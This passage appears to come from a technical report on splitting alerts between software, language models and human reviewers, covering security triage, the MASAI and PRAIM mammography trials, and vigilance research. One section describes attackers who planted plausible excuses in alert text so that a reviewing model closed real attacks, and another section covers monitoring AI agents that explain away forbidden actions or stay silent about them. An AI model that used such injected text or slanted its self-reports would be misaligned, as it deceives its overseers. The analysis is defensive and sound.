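| With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and limits on closing | 7.3 | 28 |
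| With Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |

Gemini 4 removed 90% of the false alarms, but also 12 of the 39 attacks. It removed about 44 false alarms over the day and a half that counted towards the results, or fewer than four for each attack lost. By the cost rule for thresholds, that trade is worthwhile only if missing an attack is less than four times as bad as checking a false alarm. Few security teams would accept it unless they had no time to check the 44 alerts anyway.

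Under the fixed rules in the third row, the model may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score is below 0.9. Canale also built a fuller pipeline, which had better detectors and sent every high-risk alert straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those 127 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks, but it lost four attacks in three new simulations.

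Much of the improvement came from giving the same model better alerts. In one simulation, analysts could see 37% of the attacks when Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from a simple detector and 67% when it reviewed alerts from the improved one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. But the full pipeline found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules, because most of these attacks never reached the language model.

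Language models score higher in smaller tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of 50 false alarms in one dataset. In another, GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alarms and four of the five attacks. Because the second dataset had only five attacks, each one missed lowers recall by 20 percentage points. Half of the alerts in the first dataset were attacks, a far higher share than analysts normally see.

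### A reward that favours closing

A security team can also train its own small model, which keeps its logs in-house. Canale did this with a four-billion-parameter model, first on correct examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each decision. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm, lost 1 point for closing an attack, gained half a point for sending an attack to review, and got nothing for sending a false alarm to review.

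Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack. Leaving aside smaller rewards for citing the right evidence, the expected rewards are:

Closing: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p

Review: p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, that is, when p, the probability of an attack, is below 0.4. The reward therefore encourages the model to close an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 0.1%.

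The results fit this explanation, though Canale presents it as a hypothesis. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six training runs. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five did not reliably help, partly because the training method rescales the rewards within each group of answers. A second round of training on correct examples reduced the share wrongly closed to 13%.

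The trained models also gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example contained that number, so the rule that they could close an alert only at 0.9 or above never stopped them. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on separate alerts.

### What a written reason can leave out

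Twelve astronomers scored 200 explanations that Gemini wrote for MeerLICHT images. They rated how well the explanations described the images, and the average was above 4 out of 5. But the astronomers could see the images, and someone who reads only the explanation can't tell what it omits.

Stoppa and colleagues suggest that a second language model could search the descriptions of a night's images for interesting objects, so that astronomers would not need to look at individual images. But a search for new sources near galaxies would miss any source whose description didn't mention the galaxy. The descriptions would therefore act as another filter, with its own recall. A team could measure that recall by listing the important facts in a sample of images and counting how many appear in the descriptions.

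Some omissions happen before the model writes anything. In Canale's simulation, the model received at most 25 of the events behind an alert, so its reason could not mention any others. Another system, OCR-APT, used a language model to write reports on suspected attacks. According to *ProvAgent* (2026), these reports focused on frequent minor events, such as port scans (checks for open network connections), and overlooked critical stages of the attack. ProvAgent is a later, competing system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

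Citations only partly help an analyst check a model's conclusion. Canale required the model to list the events it had relied on, and it never cited one that was missing from its evidence. In real attacks, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack, yet the model still closed many of these alerts. An analyst who checked the citations would have found that the events were in the evidence, but would still have had to judge whether they supported the conclusion.

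The reason a model gives can also contain false statements. For one alert in AstroAlertBench, a medium-sized Qwen model wrote that a source was visible in both the new image and the reference image, and concluded that it was a variable star. The model rated its interpretation 5 out of 5, but the reference image showed nothing at that position, and the object was most likely an asteroid.

Asking a model for an alternative explanation may make its text more useful. A senior astronomer marked up what all 13 configurations wrote about this alert. Of the text on alternatives, 44% was fully correct, compared with 23% for the main interpretation, and about 21% of each was clearly wrong. These figures come from one alert and one expert's judgement, but an alternative also gives the reviewer something specific to check.

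### Text inside the data

A language model reads everything in an alert, including text from the person under suspicion. An intruder may be able to choose a file name or enter the reason for an action. Canale's prompt included an instruction to treat all such text as untrusted, but this had limited effect.

Direct commands to the model rarely worked. Plausible excuses, which made the activity look like routine work, worked more often. Canale simulated an attacker who could see the model's verdict and try again. Of the attacks that Flash-Lite had not already closed, the attacker got 56% closed within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, and the attacker got 17% closed within four attempts. Real attackers would seldom see the verdict, so these figures probably overstate the danger somewhat.

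Telling the model to ignore instructions can't solve this, because an excuse is a factual claim rather than an instruction. Someone has to check the claim against a record the suspect can't edit. For example, if the text mentions approved maintenance, software can look for the approval in the maintenance schedule. Fixed rules for high-risk alerts also help, since they apply whatever the text contains. In the full pipeline, a similar attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because each attack also triggered an alert the attacker couldn't influence.

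### When the findings come from AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Their activity logs can quickly become too long for people to read, so a second language model can be the first reader here too. The studies above did not test this case, but several of their results are relevant to it.

An agent writes part of its own log, including explanations of its actions, so it is in much the same position as Canale's attacker, even if it isn't trying to deceive. An agent that has misunderstood its permissions may explain why a forbidden action was allowed, and the reader model may accept it. It is safer to record the actions separately, in a log the agent can't edit, and to send certain actions to a person whatever the explanation, perhaps including any that turn off a security control.

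Some agents also write out their reasoning, which can reveal a problem before any action does. A reader model that depends on this text can catch only the problems it mentions. If a new version of the agent writes less, or less clearly, the reader's recall can fall even though nobody has changed the reader. The developer would have to measure recall again for each version of the agent.

The reader may also have the same weaknesses as the agent, especially if both are copies of one model. Of the 225 attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 missed 26 with all five methods. A model from another company won't necessarily do better, since the models in AstroAlertBench came from five families and all failed on AGN. Before relying on a second model, a team would need to check whether it catches the first one's errors.

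The same caution applies when a model reports on itself. If an agent reports that it has broken a rule, a person should look into it, since a false report wastes only one review. A report that all is well is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent reports a problem in 60% of the cases where there is one and in 5% of the cases where there is none. When it reports nothing, the odds of a problem are multiplied by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so odds of 1 in 100 fall only to about 1 in 240. The 60% has to be measured on cases where people already know what the agent did, because the agent's reports can't show how often it stays silent about a problem.

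## Dividing cases between the machine and a limited number of reviewers

Thresholds, anomaly detectors and language models often produce more cases that a person should look at than the reviewers can handle. The software then has to decide some cases without human review, and how much the reviewers achieve depends on which cases it sends them.

### How much work fits into a day

Reviewers can keep up only if:

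V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of cases that arrive in a given period, L is the reviewer time each case needs, and C is the total reviewer time available. Naito (2026) proposes this condition in *Flow-by-Flow* for institutions such as patent offices and courts, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. A team that knows its average review time can check the condition with simple arithmetic.

In the running example, the team can do 500 reviews a day. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and a review takes 2.88 minutes on average. The stricter threshold flags 460 findings a day, so the team can review them all. If the findings became more complicated and a review took 3.2 minutes on average, the team could do only 450 reviews a day, too few to cover the same 460 findings.

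When the load exceeds capacity, reviewers either skip some cases or spend less time on each. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An institution may not notice such a decline, because most of the errors it learns about are the ones its reviewers catch. Hiring helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that growth of 30% a year cancels out a doubling of capacity in 2.6 years.

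Even a load slightly below capacity causes long delays, because findings don't arrive at regular intervals. The simplest queueing model assumes that they arrive at random times, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the reviewer takes findings in order of arrival. The mean delay in days, from arrival to the end of the review, is then:

1 / (reviews possible per day − findings per day)

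| Findings per day | Share of reviewer time needed | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 92% | 36 minutes |
| 490 | 98% | 2.4 hours |
| 510 | 102% | No limit, as the backlog grows by 10 a day |

Going from 460 to 490 findings a day adds less than 7% to the workload but quadruples the delay. Even at exactly 500, the backlog would tend to grow, because the reviewer can't recover the time lost in quiet hours.

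Bursts make the delays worse. If the same 460 findings arrived in groups of ten at random times, the mean delay would rise from 36 minutes to 3.3 hours. A single large burst can also cause delays for days. If a storm sets off 200 extra findings at once, a team already receiving 460 a day has room for only 40 more a day, so it needs five days to clear the extra ones. At 490 a day, it needs 20 days.

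The team can review the most urgent findings first, but the others then wait longer. If the backlog never clears, nobody sees the lowest-ranked findings, even though no rule suppresses them.

### Two thresholds instead of one

One way to reduce reviewers' load is to let the software settle the clear cases. In a two-threshold design, the software automatically closes cases that score below the lower threshold and acts on those that score above the upper one. Cases in between go to a person.

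The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should withhold a decision, in papers on character recognition published in 1957 and 1970. His rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and d to a human review, and the machine should decide only if the probability of its most likely answer is at least 1 − d. If the penalty for a review is a tenth of that for an error, a person should see every yes-or-no case in which the probability of "yes" is between 10% and 90%. If it is more than half, no yes-or-no case is worth sending to a person, because the machine's best guess is wrong at most half the time.

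Chow's basic rule treats all errors as equally bad, but it is easy to extend. Let p be the probability that a case is important, c the cost of a review, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_act the cost of acting wrongly. Comparing expected costs, as in the cost rule for a single threshold, shows that a review by someone who makes no mistakes is the cheapest choice when:

c / C_miss < p < 1 − c / C_act

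Suppose a review costs 1, a miss costs 1,000 and a wrong automatic action costs 50. People should then see cases with a probability between 0.1% and 98%. The lower limit is almost the same as under the single-threshold rule.

If this range contains more cases than people can review, the team can raise c in the formula until the number of cases fits the reviewers' capacity. Raising c moves both thresholds inwards. With c at 5, for example, the range narrows to 0.5% to 90%.

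### Choosing the thresholds from a review budget

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from a limit on how many cases people can review instead of from the costs. Their method tests many pairs of thresholds, discards those that send too many cases to people, and keeps the pair that does best on a chosen measure.

They tested it on 10,000 simulated cases with 900 pairs of thresholds, and repeated each test 100 times. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. When most scores were close to 0 or 1, the best F1 with a fifth of the cases reviewed was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases raised F1 by smaller and smaller amounts.

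The best thresholds depend on the team's goal. If the goal is the highest overall accuracy, the value of reviewing a case is the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. People should therefore see the cases where p is closest to 50%. Overall accuracy is a poor goal when important events are rare, because if one event in 10,000 matters, a system that closes everything is 99.99% accurate.

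Muric and Minton's formula for their main objective has a similar weakness. It counts only the important cases that the system identifies, so a system could get the highest value by labelling every case important, without any human review. Their simulations avoid this because the upper threshold never goes below 0.5. Muric and Minton also allow other objectives, and one that includes a penalty for each kind of error would be safer for monitoring.

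The framework assumes that scores are calibrated and that reviewers are always right. With perfect reviewers, another review can never make the results worse, so the simulations probably overestimate what people add. Muric and Minton deliberately assumed perfect reviewers to isolate the effect of the thresholds, and left reviewer error to later work.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real system that decides whether two records refer to the same thing. The F1 was above 0.985, with fewer than 3% of cases going to people. But nobody had checked which records really matched, so they calculated the F1 from the system's own probabilities. The test shows that the method runs on real scores, but not that the resulting decisions were correct.

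Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule that allows for reviewer error. Let q be the probability that the machine is right, r the share of cases still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. A review is worthwhile only if:

q < 1 − r − c / L

If a review costs 1% as much as an error, perfect reviewers should see every case in which the machine is less than 99% likely to be right. If 5% of cases are still wrong after review, the limit falls to 94%, and reviewing a case at 96% would do more harm than good. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical, so a team would have to measure how often its own reviewers are wrong.

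### Learning when to defer to a person

Chow's rule sends people the cases in which the machine's confidence is lowest, but people may find the same cases hard. For example, both might misread a blurred image. The table shows three cases, and a person has time to review only one.

| Case | Machine's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
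| B | 85% | 98% | +13 points |
| C | 95% | 96% | +1 point |

Chow's rule would pick A, where the machine is least certain but the person does even worse. The best choice is B.

Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained a model to either decide a case or pass it to a person, and judged it by the final decisions of the model and the person together. So the model can learn to keep the kinds of case the person tends to get wrong. They tested this with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased.

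Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their model treats "defer" as one more possible answer, next to the ordinary classes. In training, it gets credit for deferring whenever the person's recorded answer was correct. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when:

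P(person is right) > P(machine's most likely answer is right)

Real systems can fall short of this ideal. Muric and Minton mention a later result by Mozannar and colleagues that finding the best combination of a simple linear classifier and a deferral rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

The training data may be a bigger obstacle. Training the model requires cases with both the person's answer and the correct answer, including cases that the software would normally close without human review. When important events are rare, a random sample contains very few of them. The model also learns how particular reviewers perform, so a team would have to recheck it when staff leave or gain experience.

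The basic rule has no workload limit. If a person is slightly better than the machine at everything, the model defers every case to that person. If reviewers can handle only 500 cases, the team can instead rank cases by the gain from a review and send them the top 500.

With several reviewers, the software also has to choose which reviewer gets each case. Suppose a specialist and a generalist can each take one more case. On the first case, the specialist is right 95% of the time and the generalist 90%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 60%. The specialist is better at both, but should take the second case, where the difference is larger. That gives an expected 1.8 correct answers, compared with 1.55 if they swap cases.

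*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) handles larger versions of this problem. Its system estimates how likely each person is to make a mistake on each case, then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The tests used simulated fraud analysts, so they don't show how well the method would work with a real team.

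### Probability, expected loss or the value of a look

Some errors do far more harm than others, and a review can't always prevent that harm. Suppose a security analyst has three alerts left near the end of a shift but time to review only one, and the software will close the other two.

| Alert | Probability of an attack | Loss if the attack is real | Expected loss | Share of the loss a review would prevent | Value of a review |
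|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a spare laptop | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |
| Customer data copied yesterday | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Odd login to the payroll system | 30% | 300 | 90 | 80% | 72 |

The analyst would prevent the most harm by checking the payroll login. Choosing by probability would lead the analyst to the laptop instead, and choosing by expected loss would lead to the customer data, where a review could prevent little of the harm because the data are already gone.

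The three rankings put cases in the same order if every miss is equally bad and every review would prevent the same share of the loss. They differ most when some cases are beyond help or already under control, like a patient with a high sepsis score who is already on antibiotics.

The value of a review also depends on what the software would do without one. If it could disconnect the laptop automatically, the analyst's review would help only by preventing the disconnection of a healthy machine, and the chance that the laptop is healthy is one in ten.

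Ranking by value per minute makes more sense when review times differ a lot. For example, five ten-minute reviews worth 20 each prevent more harm than one 50-minute review worth 72. However, ranking by value requires someone to estimate how much a review would help. Few teams measure this, and a bad estimate could produce a worse ranking than probability alone.

### The MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening

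The best evidence on dividing cases this way comes from breast-cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, although only about one woman in 200 has cancer. Biopsies confirm the cancers that screening finds, and many of those it misses later appear in cancer registries, so researchers can measure both false alarms and missed cancers.

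Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score up to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. They were supposed to call back women whose mammograms were in the top 1% by risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

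| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of them with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. According to Hernström and colleagues, the radiologists called back only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, so they did not simply follow the software.

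The 44% refers to the number of readings, not the time they took, so the saving in hours would be smaller if the remaining readings took longer. Still, one fewer reading for most women is a large saving for a programme short of radiologists.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer were missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which screening fails to find and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it.

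ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening would not cause over 20% more interval cancers, and it did show that, though only just. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large or of the more aggressive types, but the researchers present these differences only as a description.

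Recall (here, the share of cancers that screening found) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have produced two groups with similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some of the women with these cancers may have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

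Hernström and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into the surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread, with no increase in the lowest-grade type. In Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Dr Lång of the trial team says studies of future screening rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

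The trial was randomised, so it is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the division of readings, because the AI group had all three. It also used one company's software, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A person read every mammogram, so the trial did not test letting software close cases alone.

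### The German PRAIM study

The PRAIM study tested different software in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the AI viewer for it. A case counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the viewer.

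The software sorted mammograms into three groups. It tagged 57% as "normal" and placed 1.5% in a high-risk group called the safety net. The rest had no label, so radiologists read them in the usual way.

PRAIM was much larger and more varied than MASAI, with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine, but it wasn't randomised. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the normal cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to the kinds of case that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, judging by who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the mammogram as normal.

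| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also called back slightly fewer women, though this difference could be due to chance. Before the adjustment, the difference in cancers found was less than half as large and radiologists called back more women with AI, so the conclusions depend heavily on the adjustment.

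Eisemann and colleagues tried several other adjustments, which gave similar results. They also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and, as expected, found a difference close to zero. These checks are reassuring, but no adjustment can fully replace random assignment, because radiologists may have had other, unrecorded reasons for their choice. The company that sells the software was also involved in the study.

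More than half of the increase came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The risk of finding harmless cancers may therefore be greater here than in MASAI.

PRAIM doesn't show how much time the software saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal cases are probably quicker to read even without the tag. The researchers had no reading times from the group without AI.

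### Alerts after a radiologist has seen nothing suspicious

In PRAIM, the software also gave radiologists a second chance to catch a cancer. They first read the mammogram without any marks. If they called it normal but the software had put it in the safety net, an alert marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it. The table shows what happened to these cases in the AI group.

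| Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Software put the mammogram in the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal, and the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

One in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. The alerts added little to the reviewers' workload because they appeared for fewer than 1% of women. The software's marks could not influence the first reading because the radiologist had already made an independent judgement.

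A second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have noticed some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues may go too far when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

In PRAIM, an alert led to no further action if the radiologist rejected it, unless the other reader was suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. There, a high enough AI score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects against one person dismissing a correct alert too quickly, but each extra discussion takes several people's time.

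### What would happen if nobody read the normal cases

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed every case it tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. They would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, and would have called back 15% fewer women.

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of those women. Closing these cases without a radiologist reading them would have saved about 310,000 readings but missed the 20 cancers. For each missed cancer, it would have saved nearly 170 hours of reading, at 39 seconds per reading, and spared about 94 women a needless call-back. Many programmes would have better uses for 170 hours of a radiologist's time, but the decision also depends on whether the public would accept a screening test that no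 person had looked at.

The true number of missed cancers could be higher than 20. Radiologists who worked without the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 cases tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The gap could be due to chance or to differences between the groups, but radiologists using the viewer may also have looked less carefully at mammograms tagged "normal". The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because those would appear only later, as interval cancers.

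## How people respond to a stream of machine alerts

Any plan for dividing cases between machines and people relies on an estimate of how accurate the people are. But their accuracy can change with what the machine shows them, as may have happened with the mammograms tagged "normal" in the PRAIM study.

People often blame such problems on "alarm fatigue", a term that covers at least four effects with different causes. Attention can decline during a long watch. Even a fresh reviewer tends to miss targets that rarely appear. False alarms weaken people's response to later alerts, and people are less likely to check a machine that is usually right. A remedy for one of these effects may not help with the others.

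### Declining attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch before they started to miss submarines. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one small step a second. Occasionally the pointer made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each half-hour after that.

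Real monitoring is more varied than Mackworth's dial, and the decline in performance is less consistent. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed a 90-minute video to 42 full-time camera operators, who had to spot four types of behaviour. As a group, the operators did not get worse over time. The researchers then tested 31 novices and split the operators into generalists and specialists by the type of surveillance they did at work. The novices and generalists got worse, but the specialists performed steadily for the first hour and then improved.

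The 73 participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Barry Norton, of the video software company Milestone Systems, cites the study in a trade article alongside a claim that concentration can start to decline after 20 to 30 minutes. He attributes the 50% detection rate to the 42 professionals, but the study's abstract reports it for professionals and novices together. The professionals' performance as a group did not decline, so tiredness probably explains only a small part of what they missed.

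A trial in breast-cancer screening also found no sign that tiredness mattered much. Two radiologists usually read a batch of mammograms in the same order, so both could be tired by the last ones. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through some batches in the opposite order. The trial covered almost 1.2 million women in England, and the radiologists found cancer in about 0.9% of them whether the two orders were the same or opposite.

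### Missing what rarely appears

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People gave up searching sooner when they seldom found a tool, though the tools were no harder to see.

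Some of these misses may be slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But radiologists, who can take their time, also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists from the practice read the same 100 cases as a separate set, they missed 12%.

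A stricter machine threshold can therefore help reviewers, because it makes important events more common among the alerts. In the running example with 1,000,000 events a day, important events made up 0.9% of the alerts at the looser threshold and 13% at the stricter one. Reviewers who behaved like Wolfe's volunteers would miss about 30% of the important events they examined at the looser threshold and about half that share at the stricter one.

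### Weaker responses after false alarms

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz describes experiments in which he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled the shock. When he repeated the warning, physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker than the first time.

People who fear an alarm less may still act on it, so James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) counted responses rather than measuring fear. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true.

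Answering only some of the alarms is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, though it may feel like a fair compromise. Someone who answers a random quarter of them catches only about a quarter of the real events. They should answer every alarm if a miss is much worse than a wasted check, and none otherwise.

### Relying too much on the machine

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

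Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on how people use automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that both experts and novices rely on it too much. People check the machine too little mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not correct this.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

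| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These were test cases with no patient waiting for the result, so radiologists might be more careful in a clinic.

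### Acting on alerts and relaxing between them

Joachim Meyer, an expert on warning systems, distinguishes two ways to trust a machine: compliance, which means acting when there is an alert, and reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. A nurse who runs to every alarm and never looks at a silent monitor shows a lot of both.

| | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Acts on an alert | Relaxes when there is no alert |
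| Machine error that weakens it | False alarms | Misses |
| Danger if too strong | Acting on a false alarm | Overlooking an event the machine missed |
| Danger if too weak | Ignoring a real alert | Spending too much time checking ordinary data |

Compliance and reliance aren't completely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) compared people using an aid that produced many false alarms with people using one that produced many misses. The misses seemed to affect only reliance, but the false alarms weakened both and harmed overall performance more.

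Lowering a machine's alert threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses. Staff may then ignore more alerts and also have less reason to look at the data themselves, so they may not be watching when the machine does miss something.

### The best threshold for machine and person together

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed workplaces such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then judges the situation. They treated the machine and the person as two detectors in a row, each with its own criterion, the strength of evidence it needs before it responds.

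How much evidence a person wants before acting on an alert depends on the machine's threshold for raising one. If the threshold is low, most alerts are false, so a sensible person wants stronger evidence. A low threshold also produces more alerts, which leaves less attention for each one. The threshold that is best for the machine alone can therefore be wrong for the machine and person together.

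Suppose a machine examines 10,000 events a day, of which 100 are important, and its scores for important and unimportant events form two bell curves with centres three standard deviations apart. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the machine alone is halfway between the centres. A reviewer then examines each alert using separate evidence, which gives curves for true and false alerts that are two standard deviations apart.

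The table compares two reviewers at three machine thresholds. One uses a fixed criterion halfway between the reviewer's own two curves. The other adjusts the criterion so as to act only if an alert is more likely to be true than false.

| | Halfway threshold | Half a standard deviation higher | At the centre of the important events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 755 | 309 | 63 |
| Important events among them | 93 | 84 | 50 |
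| Share of alerts that are true | 12% | 27% | 79% |
| Important events caught, fixed criterion | 79 | 71 | 42 |
| Important events caught, adjusted criterion | 47 | 58 | 48 |

A reviewer with a fixed criterion catches the most events at the middle threshold. A reviewer who adjusts the criterion catches 11 more there, with about the same number of wrong actions (15 instead of 16). At the highest threshold, the machine flags too few important events for the reviewer to compensate.

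These figures assume that the reviewer examines 755 alerts as carefully as 63. If the heavier load reduced the distance between the reviewer's curves from 2 to 1.5 standard deviations, the adjusting reviewer would catch only 27 important events at the halfway threshold.

The adjusting reviewer is trying to make as few mistakes as possible, while the designers considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the reviewer weighed mistakes as the designers did and had enough time, they would catch 92 important events at the halfway threshold and 84 at the middle one, so the designers' choice would be right after all. But the reviewer would also act on more than 400 false alarms a day. Before raising a threshold, a team should therefore check whether its reviewers know how bad a miss is, and whether their managers punish them for false alarms.

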